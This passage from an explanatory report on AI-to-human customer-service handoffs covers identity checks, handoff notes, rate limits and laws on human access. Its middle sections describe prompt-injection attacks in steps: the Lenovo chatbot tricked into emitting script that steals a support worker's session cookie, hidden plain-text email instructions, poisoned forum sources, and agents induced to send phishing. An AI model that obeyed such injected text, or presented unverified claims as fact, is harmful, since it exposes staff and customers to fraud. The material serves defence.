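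The record protects Priya only if the firm has matched it to the right person. Microsoft's *Identify customers automatically* explains that Dynamics 365 can search for a customer by the name, email address or phone number given before a chat, and links the record if exactly one matches. An AI agent can pass along the same details when it escalates. This helps an employee find the file, but if a firm also used that link to route chats to a preferred representative, anyone who typed a client's email address might reach the client's account manager. The example firm therefore requires clients to sign in before it connects them live to Priya, and a client who has only returned a code can leave her a message.

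Some clients will still get slower service than before. A client who phones from a car and cannot sign in has to wait for Priya to call back on the number she has for him. A prospective client has no record, so it starts in the unverified lane, and the firm may lose a sale if nobody there passes on the enquiry.

A client may also need someone other than the account manager, such as Omar, to sort out a misdirected payment. The agent cannot connect the client to Omar, but Priya can ask him to join the case. If he agrees, the record lists him as a contact for that client until the case closes, and the router can send him the client's messages about it.

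## What the employee receives with the handoff

When Priya accepts a client's conversation, she sees a few fields filled in by code, a summary written by the model, and the transcript. The client typed half of the transcript, and the model wrote the other half and the summary in response to him. An outside sender therefore shapes most of what an employee reads in a handoff. Priya reads it in the trusted internal tool she uses to look up accounts and issue refunds, and her browser may even treat the sender's text as part of that tool.

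### Lenovo's chatbot and the support worker's browser

Lenovo had this problem with Lena, its website's customer-service chatbot. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack that needed only one 400-character message and a request for a human agent.

1. The sender asks about a laptop and, in the same message, tells Lena how to format its answer. The answer then contains web-page code.
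2. Lenovo's server saves the answer in the conversation history with the code intact.
3. The sender asks for a person, and a support worker opens the conversation.
4. The worker's browser loads the history and runs the code as though Lenovo had written it. The code sends the worker's session cookie, which holds the secret that keeps the worker logged in, to a server that the sender controls.

The attack relied on Lenovo treating its own chatbot's text as safe to display, even though the attacker controlled what the chatbot wrote. The code also ran in the attacker's own browser, but there it could expose only his own session. When he asked for a person, the code reached a support worker, whose session was worth stealing. Neither an identity check nor a routing table would have stopped him, because a signed-in customer can send the same message and he could use any support worker's session.

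With the stolen cookie, an attacker could enter the support system as that worker without a username or password, then read live chats and perhaps old ones. Cybernews adds that such code could change what staff see on the page, record what they type or send them to a fake login page. It also suggests that an attacker might be able to run commands on the company's computers, but its researchers didn't try this. That claim is weaker than the others because browsers normally prevent web pages from running such commands.

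It isn't clear whether the researchers took a real worker's cookie. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* states that they obtained active session cookies from human support staff. Cybernews explains that the theft happens once a worker opens the chat, but does not plainly say that the researchers carried it out on a real worker. Lenovo confirmed the underlying flaw, cross-site scripting, in which a website runs code that an outsider has placed on one of its pages.

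The researchers found the flaw on 22 July 2025 and told Lenovo the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the problem by 18 August. Lenovo's statement, printed in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In*, thanked the researchers and said the company had deployed a solution "without putting our customers at risk". It does not mention support staff or whether anyone had already used the flaw. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether criminals had done so. Nobody has publicly reported a real attack on Lenovo by this method.

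### Displaying the model's output safely

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises builders to treat the model like any other user, so other software should not trust its output. Before a page displays the output, the software should escape it by replacing the characters that mark the start of web-page code. The browser then displays any code as text instead of running it.

The right way to escape text depends on where it will appear, since a character that is harmless in a web page may be dangerous in a database command. The example firm should therefore escape text when it displays it, which also covers conversations saved before anyone knew of the problem. Cybernews recommends cleaning the text before storage as well, which is a sensible second safeguard.

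A second measure, a Content Security Policy, limits the damage if some code gets through. The website gives the browser a list of the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other material. A strict list would probably have stopped the worker's browser from contacting the attacker's server. The website can also block scripts on the page from reading its session cookie, though a script could still press buttons in the worker's name.

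Cybernews also advises firms to restrict the characters that customers may type. This helps less, because a customer can ask for code in ordinary words and the model can write it. The researchers partly blame the model's "people-pleasing", but its answer would have done no harm if the support page had displayed it as plain text.

At the example firm, the same rule has to cover the summary, the tool fields and the sender's name. Links need care even when the page displays them safely, because an employee can still click one and reach a fake login page, as in the campaign Larsen described.

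### Messages that staff misread

Escaping stops code in a message from running, but the message can still be false. In the DEF CON research cited earlier for identity failures, De Ceukelaire also looked at what staff see on their screens.

One attack used fake quoted email. Mail programs usually copy earlier messages below a reply and mark each copied line. Some support software reads these marks and displays the copied lines as separate messages from their supposed authors, so a sender can type an invented exchange in the same format. In Intigriti's example, the staff screen showed an approval from the company's own support address, although the attacker had written every line. The agent took this as an internal approval and went ahead with a $4,200 refund.

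An employee would have had little reason to doubt the approval, because it looked like any other message from a colleague. But the example firm has its own record of what it sent. Its software should label a message as the firm's only if it appears in that record, and show everything else as text the sender quoted.

Another attack showed the employee and the agent different text in the same email. An email can contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version. In this attack, the formatted version, which mail programs usually display, was an ordinary password reset request, but the agent read the plain-text version, which contained a different instruction. A sender can also put invisible text in the formatted version, or link to an image on a server that sends one picture to people and another to AI agents.

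An employee who suspects a bad summary will normally open the original message, but here she would find nothing wrong with it. The firm can solve this by showing her the exact text the model received, next to the formatted version if she needs it. It can also block images from outside servers for both her and the model.

A transcript may include messages from someone outside the conversation. Many support systems give each case its own email address with a predictable number in it, and Intigriti describes how a stranger could use this to add a message to other people's open cases. The firm should hold back any email from a sender who isn't part of the case, or at least label it clearly.

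The sources an agent cites can also mislead staff. De Ceukelaire posted a comment on a company's public forum about a promotional code that did not exist. The company's software had copied the forum into the agent's reference material with the official pages, so the staff screen cited his comment as if it were an internal document. A citation should at least show whether an employee or a member of the public wrote the page.

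Intigriti concludes that human oversight does not inherently make these systems safer. Its examples support the narrower claim that an employee can't detect a lie if everything she can check it against comes from the liar. Calling the customer back on a number already on file gives her an independent way to check.

### How a summary turns a claim into a fact

A note can be misleading even when the sender is honest and the display is accurate. Suppose someone writes, "I'm the account owner. I've moved, and yesterday Jane said she'd change my delivery address." The model first summarises this as "The sender says she is the account owner and that Jane agreed to change her address." The staff screen's list of waiting conversations has room for only one line for each, so the model shortens the summary to "Account owner, address change agreed with Jane."

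Neither step adds anything the sender didn't say. But the words "the sender says" are easy to cut, because they don't describe the address change itself. The employee who opens the conversation sees two statements in the firm's own software and may reasonably think somebody has checked them.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that handoffs between AI agents often omit that a claim was unverified, and that approvals of risky actions then rise. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found a similar loss when comparing full transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened ones. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, the everyday phrases speakers use to show they are unsure. Formal expressions of uncertainty became somewhat more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. Customers also tend to express doubt informally,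 so shortening could easily turn "I think it was Jane, or someone like that" into "Jane".

A firm can tell the model to keep phrases such as "the sender says", and this probably helps. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) used invented statements about fictional colleagues to examine what preserves a speaker's degree of certainty when an AI system shortens its notes. It describes the failure as a system overstating its confidence to its own operator, and its remedy changes how the system records what somebody told it. The equivalent for a handoff would be to label each statement "claimed by the sender" from the beginning instead of relying on the wording of a sentence.

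Errors accumulate when each summary is based on the previous one. If each rewriting keeps "the sender says" in 90 per cent of cases, and the losses are independent, the phrase remains after three rewritings in 73 per cent of cases (0.9³). The firm can reduce this loss by having the model write every summary from the original transcript.

It also needs to check whether the summary presents claims as facts. The questions for human reviewers in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) cover the customer's problem, the actions taken, any promise made to the customer and inaccurate information in general, but not this specific error. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has more suitable questions, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" or presents something tentative as established. *DIAL-SUMMER*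 (2026) adds another error, attributing one speaker's words to the other. In a handoff, that error could turn the sender's account of Jane's promise into a promise by the firm.

A false claim can also end up in the customer's permanent record. A Zendesk customer tested this by starting a chat in a private browser window and typing the email address of somebody the system already knew. The software added the conversation to that person's history without verification (Matthew14, 2024, *Associating unauthenticated chat and messaging with an end user*). A Zendesk employee confirmed in April 2025 that the system made this link automatically. An employee who later checked a suspicious story against that history might find the impostor's earlier chat and take it as support.

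### A poor handoff note and a sound one

Suppose the person who claims that Jane agreed to the address change has not signed in. The firm emails a one-time code to the address on file, and the person returns it, so her verification level is "contact confirmed". The router sends her to the billing queue. A poor note would read as follows.

> Verified account owner has moved and needs her delivery address changed today. Jane approved this yesterday. Customer is frustrated. URGENT.

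The employee cannot tell from this note how the firm verified the sender or who says that Jane approved the change. The term "account owner" is also too strong, because a returned code cannot show that the sender owns the account.

A sound note has two separate parts. Code writes the upper part from the firm's own records.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | 40117 |
| Verification level | Contact confirmed |
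| Method | One-time code, sent to an email address on file since 2023 |
| Time | 14:02 today; valid until 14:32 |
| Not proved | That the sender owns the account. Someone else may be able to read this inbox. |
| Records searched | No open case with Jane; no approval for an address change |
| Needed for an address change | Sign-in and a fresh confirmation of the new address |

The model writes the lower part, under a fixed heading that the model cannot alter.

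> The sender says (not checked):
> – she is the account owner and has moved
> – Jane agreed yesterday to change the delivery address
> – she needs the change made today

With this note, the employee knows she can discuss the order but must ask the sender to sign in and confirm the new address. She can also ask Jane. The lack of a record doesn't prove the sender wrong, since Jane may have promised something and forgotten to write it down.

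Code, not the model, fills in the "Not proved" field, using a sentence the firm has written in advance for each verification level. For a signed-in customer, the sentence might be "Somebody logged in to this account, but another person may be using the device." It appears even when the model has written a confident summary or none.

A sender may try to imitate the upper part by typing "Verification level: signed in" in the chat. The staff screen should therefore keep the upper part in its own panel, where no text from the conversation can appear. The panel should also be read-only. According to a 2024 version of Zendesk's instructions, staff can edit a chat customer's name and email address even when the customer has signed in. An employee who changes an address at a sender's request could make a later note look more reliable than it is.

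Existing products already supply some of the information for the upper part. An example record in Zendesk's developer documentation has fields that show whether a user has signed in and whether their email address is verified. But these fields depend on the settings behind them. New Zendesk accounts attach only verified email addresses to a customer's profile, while older accounts also accept addresses people type into a chat and mark them as unverified. Another setting lets someone who hasn't signed in claim an address already verified for another person. Zendesk recommends against this setting and warns that the verification status is then "no longer trustworthy".

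The longer note also takes employees more time to read. If each note takes 15 seconds more, the firm's 80 handoffs an hour use another 20 minutes of staff time, a sixth of the 120 minutes it has to spare. The firm could reduce this by showing only the verification level and the "Not proved" sentence at first, with the other fields one click away.

### Whether a "verified" badge makes staff too trusting

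Many firms would prefer a simple badge to seven fields. Zendesk shows a green check mark beside the name of a customer who has signed in, and beside each message the customer sends after that. This lets an employee see which messages arrived before the sign-in. Zendesk tells staff that authenticated customers give them "an extra level of security and confidence".

That confidence is partly justified, since most impostors cannot sign in as their victims. But the badge doesn't show what the firm verified, and a thief with a stolen password gets the same check mark as the account's owner. A missing check mark is also hard to interpret. According to Zendesk, some accounts show the mark on no more than 100 of a customer's active cases, and it does not appear when a conversation moves to email.

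Whether a badge does more good than harm depends on how much less careful it makes employees. In the earlier example, 20 hostile people asked for a person and two passed the identity check. Suppose all 20 reach an employee, and that without badges the employees grant 10 per cent of their improper requests, so two succeed.

With badges, employees might become more careful about the 18 people who don't have one and grant only 5 per cent of their requests, which is 0.9 on average. If they grant a share b of the requests from the two people who do have one, the expected number of successes is

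0.9 + 2b.

If b stays at 10 per cent, the total falls from 2 to 1.1. If b rises above 55 per cent, more fraud succeeds than before. These rates are invented, but they show that an accurate badge can still do harm.

There is some experimental evidence of this effect, but it comes from tests of AI models. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) set up tasks in which one AI model delegates work to four others, one of which has a harmful goal. The delegating model sees a label for each of the four, giving information such as which model it is. In one experiment, when Mao and colleagues added proof that the labels were genuine, a score for the harm remaining at the end (higher is worse) rose in all three software environments, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and from 16.7 to 16.9. They attribute the increase to the proof making the labels more credible.

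Mao and colleagues tested software agents, not support staff, with only one model in charge. The smallest of the three increases is too slight to mean much. With the proof, the model in charge also missed fewer signs of danger in two of the environments. Hiding the labels improved most measurements but reduced the final harm in only one environment. A support worker could not do her job with the labels hidden, because she has to know whose account she is working on.

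The experiment does resemble a handoff in that verifying which model is giving advice doesn't make the advice safe, just as verifying a customer's identity doesn't make his request proper. A support worker may understand this better than the model did, especially after training, or she may be too busy to think about it.

The example firm can make its badge more precise by replacing "Verified" with "Signed in to account 40117 at 13:40". It can also have code block an address change in the employee's software until the customer has confirmed the new address, so that even an employee who trusts the badge too much cannot make the change. Code cannot block some actions, such as telling a caller when Jane finishes work. For requests like these, the firm could send its staff scripted handoffs, half with a badge and half without, and compare how often staff comply.

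## Limiting how many handoffs reach staff

Asking for a person takes a sender about ten seconds, and a script can repeat the request with no effort, but each handoff takes an employee at the example firm six minutes. A good routing table and an honest note don't fix this imbalance, because the employee still has to open the conversation to find out that the handoff was pointless. The firm also needs rate limits, which cap how many requests the system accepts in a given time from each sender, for each destination or in total.

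### Why a few extra requests make everyone wait

The firm's ten support staff have a combined 120 spare minutes in a normal hour. They need this time to clear backlogs after busy spells, because handoffs arrive unevenly. Fifteen false handoffs take up 90 of those minutes, leaving 30. Call centres estimate the resulting waits with the Erlang C formula.

Let N be the number of employees, λ the number of handoffs per hour and S the average handling time in hours. The load a = λ × S is then the average number of employees who are busy. As long as a is smaller than N, the probability that a new arrival has to wait is

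C = T / (T + Σ aᵏ/k!), where T = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1. The average wait, counting those who don't wait at all, is

C × S / (N − a).

At 80 handoffs an hour, the load is 8, so two employees are free on average. C is 0.41, and the average wait is 0.41 × 6 / 2, or about 1.2 minutes. Adding 15 false handoffs an hour leaves only half an employee free on average, which quadruples the second part of the formula, from 6 / 2 to 6 / 0.5, and doubles C.

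| False handoffs per hour | Staff time in use | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes |
| 5 | 85% | 53% | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 4.0 minutes |
| 15 | 95% | 83% | 9.9 minutes |
| 19 | 99% | 96% | 58 minutes |

At 20 false handoffs an hour, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. Fifteen an hour, or one message every four minutes, is enough to make customers wait eight times as long as usual. If the firm lets only five of those 15 through to staff, the wait falls to 2.1 minutes.

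These figures assume that handoffs arrive at random, that any of the ten employees can take any handoff, and that nobody hangs up. They also assume that honest and false handoffs both take six minutes on average, with wide variation. If every handoff took exactly six minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. The formula gives a long-run average. At 95 handoffs an hour, the queue takes many hours to reach that average, so a one-hour attack would do less harm. In practice, some customers hang up, which shortens the wait for the others. Those who leave are honest customers, since a script can wait indefinitely.

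### Token buckets

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. As IPThreat's *Token Buckets, Sliding Windows, and the Rate Limiting Gaps Attackers Exploit* explains, each sender (or whatever else the firm is counting) has a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. Each request uses one token, and the software rejects requests while the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r per hour, then in t hours it admits at most

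b + rt

requests, because it can start with no more than b tokens and gains only rt more. A customer with two problems can therefore ask for help twice in five minutes, but cannot keep doing so all day.

It is easy to set the limit too high, because a bucket can let through its full capacity plus whatever refills during the hour. Jane, one of the ten support staff, has time for two extra handoffs an hour. A bucket with a capacity of two and a refill of two per hour can let four through in the first hour. With a capacity of one and a refill of one per hour, she gets at most two in any hour.

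The firm also has to decide what to count. It could use three kinds of bucket at once, and allow a request only if each bucket that applies to it has a token.

| Bucket for | Example setting | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sender | Capacity 2, one more every four hours | One address sending 15 requests an hour | One person using 15 addresses |
| Each named employee | Capacity 1, one more per hour | A third extra handoff to Jane within the hour | The same requests spread over ten employees |
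| All unverified senders together | Capacity 5, 25 more per hour | A flood that takes up all ten employees | A few requests all aimed at one person |

The bucket for a named employee lets someone with an open case use up Jane's tokens, so her other customers cannot reach her. The per-sender bucket reduces this problem by limiting each address to four requests in an eight-hour day. A supervisor can also block that sender from requesting Jane.

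None of these buckets stops someone who needs only one well-prepared request, such as the stranger who wants Omar to change a supplier's bank account. Rate limits protect staff time and slow down anyone who learns by trial and error, but the identity checks and the call-back to the supplier still have to stop the fraud.

### Whose requests count together

A per-sender limit fails when the firm doesn't recognise a repeat sender. Inti De Ceukelaire, for example, got extra guesses at a one-time code by respelling an email address. The firm should first normalise each contact, reducing different spellings of it to one form. It can ignore capital letters, write every phone number in international format and drop the optional tag after a plus sign where the mail provider supports such tags. If the sender has signed in, it is better to count by account number than by any address.

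These counters should cover chat, email and phone together, like the firm's count of wrong codes. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that a limit in one place may protect one component but shift the overload to others. If only chat has a cap, a sender who reaches it can phone instead, and many honest customers will. Retries also add to the load, so the reply to a refused request should state when to try again.

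A limit can also block legitimate customers if it counts several people as one. Everyone in a large office may reach the firm's website through one network address, and a couple may share a phone number. If the firm allows two handoff requests per network address, the third person in that office to have a problem can't reach staff.

An attacker can also use up another customer's allowance by typing that customer's email address into the chat. The firm can avoid this by counting unconfirmed uses of an address separately from requests made after its owner has signed in or entered a code sent to it. Longer waits are also less harsh on customers than a complete block. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user's request to ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses in North America, cites older NIST advice suggesting a longer wait after each failed login.

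### When one attacker uses up the shared allowance

The most serious objection is to the cap on all unverified senders together. Code cannot distinguish the honest senders from an attacker, so an attacker can block every other unverified sender by using up the shared allowance. Without the cap, he would have had to overwhelm the staff themselves, which would have taken 20 requests an hour.

Suppose 20 of the firm's 80 honest handoffs an hour come from unverified senders, and the cap admits 25 unverified requests an hour, first come, first served. If an attacker adds 15 false requests an hour, about 14 of the 20 honest senders get in. If the attacker adds 180, only two or three do. Either way, staff receive 85 handoffs an hour and the average wait stays at about 2.1 minutes, so a manager who watches only the wait will not notice the problem.

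One defense is to give each sender a fair share. The router fills the 25 places in rounds, taking one request from each sender before it takes a second from any. All 20 honest senders then get a place, and the attacker gets the remaining five, however many requests he sends. Rounds work much like the per-sender bucket but are more flexible, because a customer with several problems can use places nobody else wants.

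Fair shares depend on the attacker having one identity. If he sends each of his 180 requests from a different address, 200 apparent senders compete for 25 places, and the 20 honest ones again get only two or three.

| How the firm fills 25 places | False requests | Honest senders admitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| By order of arrival | 180 from one address | 2.5 |
| In rounds | 180 from one address | 20 |
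| In rounds | 180 from 180 addresses | 2.5 |

If the firm doesn't confirm email addresses, a sender can create new identities for free by making addresses up. The firm can require the sender to return a code sent to the address, but an attacker may be able to buy accounts that pass this check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a growing and openly fraudulent market in email accounts, which it attributes to weak fraud prevention at the large mail providers. DomainTools is a security company with an interest in the problem, and it gives no price that would show how much a code check adds to an attacker's costs. The check still makes a flood of requests more expensive than one sent from invented addresses.

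The firm can also reserve capacity for verified customers, who send the other 60 requests an hour. The cap on unverified senders already provides much of this protection, because it prevents a flood from raising the average wait above about 2.1 minutes. But anyone can open a customer account, so an attacker could use new accounts to take the reserved places. The firm could keep those places for accounts with at least one past order and count the rest toward the cap on unverified senders. This protects most existing customers and makes no difference to honest people without accounts.

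Finally, the firm can offer people a call-back when staff are full. Staff can return the calls in a quieter hour, and nobody has to wait in a queue. But an attacker can fill the call-back list too, and staff still have to make a call for each false entry. If he leaves other people's numbers, the firm will call strangers who never contacted it. The call-backs in the routing table avoid this because they use only contacts on file, but a sender who isn't a customer has no contact on file.

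### The Zendesk spam waves

Attackers have already used customer-service software to bother strangers in this way by email. Many companies that use Zendesk let anyone submit a request without signing in. An attacker fills in the form with a stranger's email address and a subject line of his choice. The software then opens a support ticket and automatically emails the stranger a confirmation, a form of abuse Zendesk calls relay spam.

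KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described the abuse in October, after its author received dozens of such messages from The Washington Post alone. Some contained insults, and others announced a supposed police investigation. The messages came from the companies' own domains, so a reply would have gone to a real help desk.

A much larger wave of spam began on 18 January 2026. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* lists Discord, Dropbox, Riot Games and two Tennessee state departments among the organisations whose systems sent the emails. Most of the emails got past spam filters. Some people said they received more than 1,000 messages, according to Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026). Neither outlet found harmful links in the emails, and Malwarebytes could not explain the motive.

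Zendesk responded with closer monitoring and new limits, but the emails returned. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, recorded the new wave on 5 February. TechRadar inferred in *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* that the new measures weren't working. That conclusion may be too strong, because nobody has published how many emails each wave contained. Many of the new emails also asked people to activate an account, so the attackers may have moved from the request form to the sign-up page. Zendesk later added automatic bot checks to its registration and password-reset pages.

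On 26 February Zendesk (2026) announced a stronger measure. When someone submits a request through a help centre without signing in, Zendesk now suspends the ticket and emails a link to the address on the form. The request reaches the ordinary staff queue only after the address's owner clicks the link or an employee releases the ticket. The company began switching this on in March. It said that rate limits and detection help, but called verification "a targeted, more reliable control". The rule doesn't cover requests that arrive by email, messaging or phone. Zendesk's *Changelog* records the same change for requests that other software submits without signing in.

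In Tommy12's *Verification for anonymous help center requests* (2026), a thread on Zendesk's forum, many of the company's customers complained about the short notice and the extra step for honest users. One was an email provider whose users often write because they can't open their email. It had told Zendesk that a script could create more than 6,000 accounts, each triggering a welcome email, and it wanted a limit of perhaps 20 new accounts a minute instead of verification. Creating 6,000 accounts would then have taken five hours, which would not have prevented the emails but would have given somebody time to notice them.

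On 19 March, Zendesk added a switch to turn verification off, and one of its product managers wrote in Tommy12's thread that verification was "not our preferred method for stopping spam", although he still strongly recommended it. He hoped that limits and detection could stop attackers without blocking anyone else. He said the usual sign of relay spam was one anonymous submitter using many different addresses. A limit on each address would miss this pattern, but a limit on each submitter would catch it if the software could recognise that the requests came from the same submitter.

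The disagreement is partly about whom each measure protects. Verification keeps false tickets away from staff, and the standard verification email contains none of the attacker's words. But Zendesk sends one for every anonymous request, even to an address that its owner has verified before, so without a rate limit a stranger could still receive hundreds of them. Zendesk maintains that relay spam is a possible side effect of letting unverified users submit requests, not a vulnerability in its product. That describes the mechanism fairly, though the company did eventually change the default.

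None of these reports mentions an AI agent's handoff. The people who suffered most were outside the companies, but employees were affected too. Roll20, an online gaming company that uses Zendesk, says in its notice *Verification for Help Center Requests* that the attacks clog support queues. It also mentions attempts to defraud people in the name of its help centre, whereas the January reports found no such attempts.

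An AI agent can create the same vulnerability. Most chatbots can email a copy of the conversation, and Intigriti describes how an outsider could trick an agent into writing and sending phishing emails. The example firm should send an unconfirmed address only a fixed message that leaves out the sender's name, subject line and any other text the sender supplied. It should also cap how many messages one address can receive in a day, regardless of how many senders request them.

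### Longer requests

A rate limit caps the number of requests, but staff time also depends on how long each one takes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies public bodies that face more work because people use AI to write to them. It separates quantitative flooding, in which more requests arrive, from qualitative flooding, in which each request becomes more complex, and notes that rate limits are unlikely to help with the latter.

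Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and considered 2,288 government services. They kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a change in demand. In half of these cases, requests became both more numerous and more complex. In 34 they became only more complex, and in eight only more numerous. In one case, involving Germany's social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

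The proportions are uncertain because officials can recognise AI-written text more easily than they can explain a rise in short online forms, so the collection probably contains too many cases of AI-written text. Some of the increases also began before the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of the extra demand AI caused. They judge the strain so far to be moderate.

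At the example firm, a small increase in the complexity of handoffs would do as much harm as a flood of them. If customers started using AI to write their complaints, and the average handoff took seven minutes instead of six, the firm would still receive 80 an hour, so no rate limit would take effect. But the load would rise to 9.3, and the average wait would go from 1.2 minutes to about 8.1. If handoffs averaged seven and a half minutes, the staff could no longer keep up.

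The firm could limit how much text reaches an employee. Intercom's escalation call accepts up to 10,000 characters, which would take about seven minutes to read. The firm could also count staff minutes instead of requests against a sender's bucket, deducting them after each conversation. That would restrain someone who keeps an employee talking for an hour, but it would also penalise an honest customer with a difficult problem, so it is safer to alert a supervisor when the bucket runs out than to block the sender automatically.

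Most of the people in these cases were acting in good faith. Public bodies have often responded to surges with fees, identity checks or limits per claimant. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to be effective against rising numbers, but warn that they deter poorer people and those less used to digital services more than others. A firm can automatically enforce a limit per person if it can reliably identify each one, but many of the people who need a handoff don't have an identity the firm can check.

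### Telling people from programs

If software could recognise automated senders, the firm might limit them without limiting people. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested how far a website can distinguish between people, simple scripts, and AI agents that use a language model to choose their actions. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three AI agents made 720 visits to a test site to carry out shopping tasks. Xu and Li then trained four classifiers on features such as mouse movements, scrolling and timing.

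The classifiers labelled 95.8 per cent of the test visits correctly on average. They sometimes confused scripts with AI agents, but never confused people with programs. That is encouraging, but the test included only 24 visits by people, all made by the same four people. Even if the visits were independent, finding no errors in 24 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 12 per cent. At that rate the firm would wrongly treat more than nine of its 80 honest customers an hour as programs.

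A browser's technical traces were less useful on their own. Scripts and AI agents built with the same tools had identical network fingerprints, and an ordinary Chrome browser matched several of the automated set-ups. If the example firm gave each fingerprint its own bucket, a script could take the places of honest customers who share its fingerprint. Xu and Li also consider timing unreliable because a script's author can easily change it. The experiment covered only a website, and emails have no mouse movements to measure.

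Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished AI agents from people would not identify the senders the firm should refuse, because an attacker can use an AI agent and so can a customer who wants to report two charges for one order. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that organisations can no longer simply assume a human is on the other side. The firm can count an assistant's requests as coming from the customer who authorised it, so that she gets the same allowance whether she types the message herself or has a program do it.

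## Customers who cannot prove who they are

An identity check tests whether the sender still has a phone, an inbox or a password, and losing one of these is a common reason to ask for help. A strict check therefore refuses many of the customers who most need to reach staff, and the average pass rate does not show this. In the earlier example, the firm's check wrongly refused 49 of 980 honest senders, or 5 per cent. If 40 of the 980 had lost access to their account or phone, and 32 of those 40 failed the check, it would have refused 80 per cent of that group. It would have refused only 17 of the other 940, or less than 2 per cent.

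These numbers are invented, but a committee of the California Assembly makes the related argument that an endless loop of automated chatbot replies does particular harm to people with sensitive or urgent problems, such as disputed transactions, debts and healthcare. A customer who disputes a payment may well have lost control of her account to the person who made it.

### Who fails, and why

A thief who takes over an account can change the password and phone number, so that he passes the firm's checks and the owner fails them. Some Instagram users who lost accounts through Meta's support assistant complained that they could not reach a person. A customer who has lost her phone has a milder version of this problem, since she may know her password but still be unable to confirm a refund.

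A man whose wife has died may need to stop a delivery to her. He says openly that he isn't the account holder, so a check that verifies the account holder cannot help him. He could pass it with her password, but only by pretending to be her. A daughter who handles her father's bills while he is in hospital has the same problem.

People in distress may have all the required details and still fail the check. A customer who has just realised she sent her savings to a fraudster may mistype a code three times. Someone who mentions suicide needs a response before any identity check.

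Other people have no account. A guest may smell burning from a heater the firm sold to his host, or a security researcher may find a flaw in the firm's website. Their identity hardly matters, because staff can test the heater or the website themselves.

### NatWest's agent and customers in distress

NatWest's agent for suspicious payments relies on a separate model to detect customers who are vulnerable or want to stop. Atreya and colleagues tested this model with trigger phrases and counted how often each led to the right handoff.

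At the reported recall of more than 90 per cent, almost one in ten customers who needed a handoff could still have stayed in the chat. The paper gives no separate figure for vulnerable customers and does not list the phrases. The result is therefore weak evidence about a customer who hides her distress or describes it in an unexpected way.

The paper's largest gain was in sorting cases into fraud, scam and dispute. In tests on simulated customers modelled on transcripts of real phone calls, the agent using GPT-5 was 30.6 per cent more accurate than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's specialists tried the agent, the gain was 16.0 per cent. People who gave up before reaching anyone probably left no usable transcript, so the simulated customers may under-represent those who struggle most to get help.

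The bank's filter also blocks messages in languages other than English. This stops some attacks, but it also blocks a frightened customer who falls back on her first language. The example firm could keep such a message away from the model and still offer to connect the sender to an employee. It could also make this offer, without an identity check, when it detects distress. Anyone can fake distress, so the employee who answers must not be able to do anything that would benefit someone faking it.

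### Laws on reaching a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) forbids companies from serving customers only through machines. If a customer asks for a person at any point in the conversation, the company must provide one who answers in real time. Companies must answer 95 per cent of these requests within three minutes, on average. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as water, energy and transport, though banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026).

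Articles 1 to 22, which include all the duties on how companies treat customers, contain no ban on identity checks. A check that customers must pass before they reach anyone would still be hard to reconcile with a right to a person from the start, because some customers would never pass. A few other provisions also matter for people without proof:

- A company must presume that a customer is vulnerable, for the purpose of making its service accessible, if she says that she is. An impostor can say so too. The claim can reasonably affect how patiently staff help, but it shouldn't affect what they may do to an account.
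- The definition of a customer includes people billed for a service they never ordered. Someone in whose name a thief opened an account is therefore covered, although she never had its password. The guest who smelt the heater probably isn't.
- If a complaint is incomplete, the company must allow at least ten working days to complete it, after which it counts as resolved. The article does not define "incomplete". A company that applied it to missing proof of identity could close the case of somebody who will never have that proof.
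- The employee must identify herself at the start of the conversation, within data-protection rules. This could help someone who is pursuing her. The article does not ask for a full name, so a staff number might be enough, but a company would need legal advice on that.

California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* contrasts it with laws in Maine and Utah, which focus on telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. A call-back can therefore satisfy the Californian law, whereas Spain requires a live answer.

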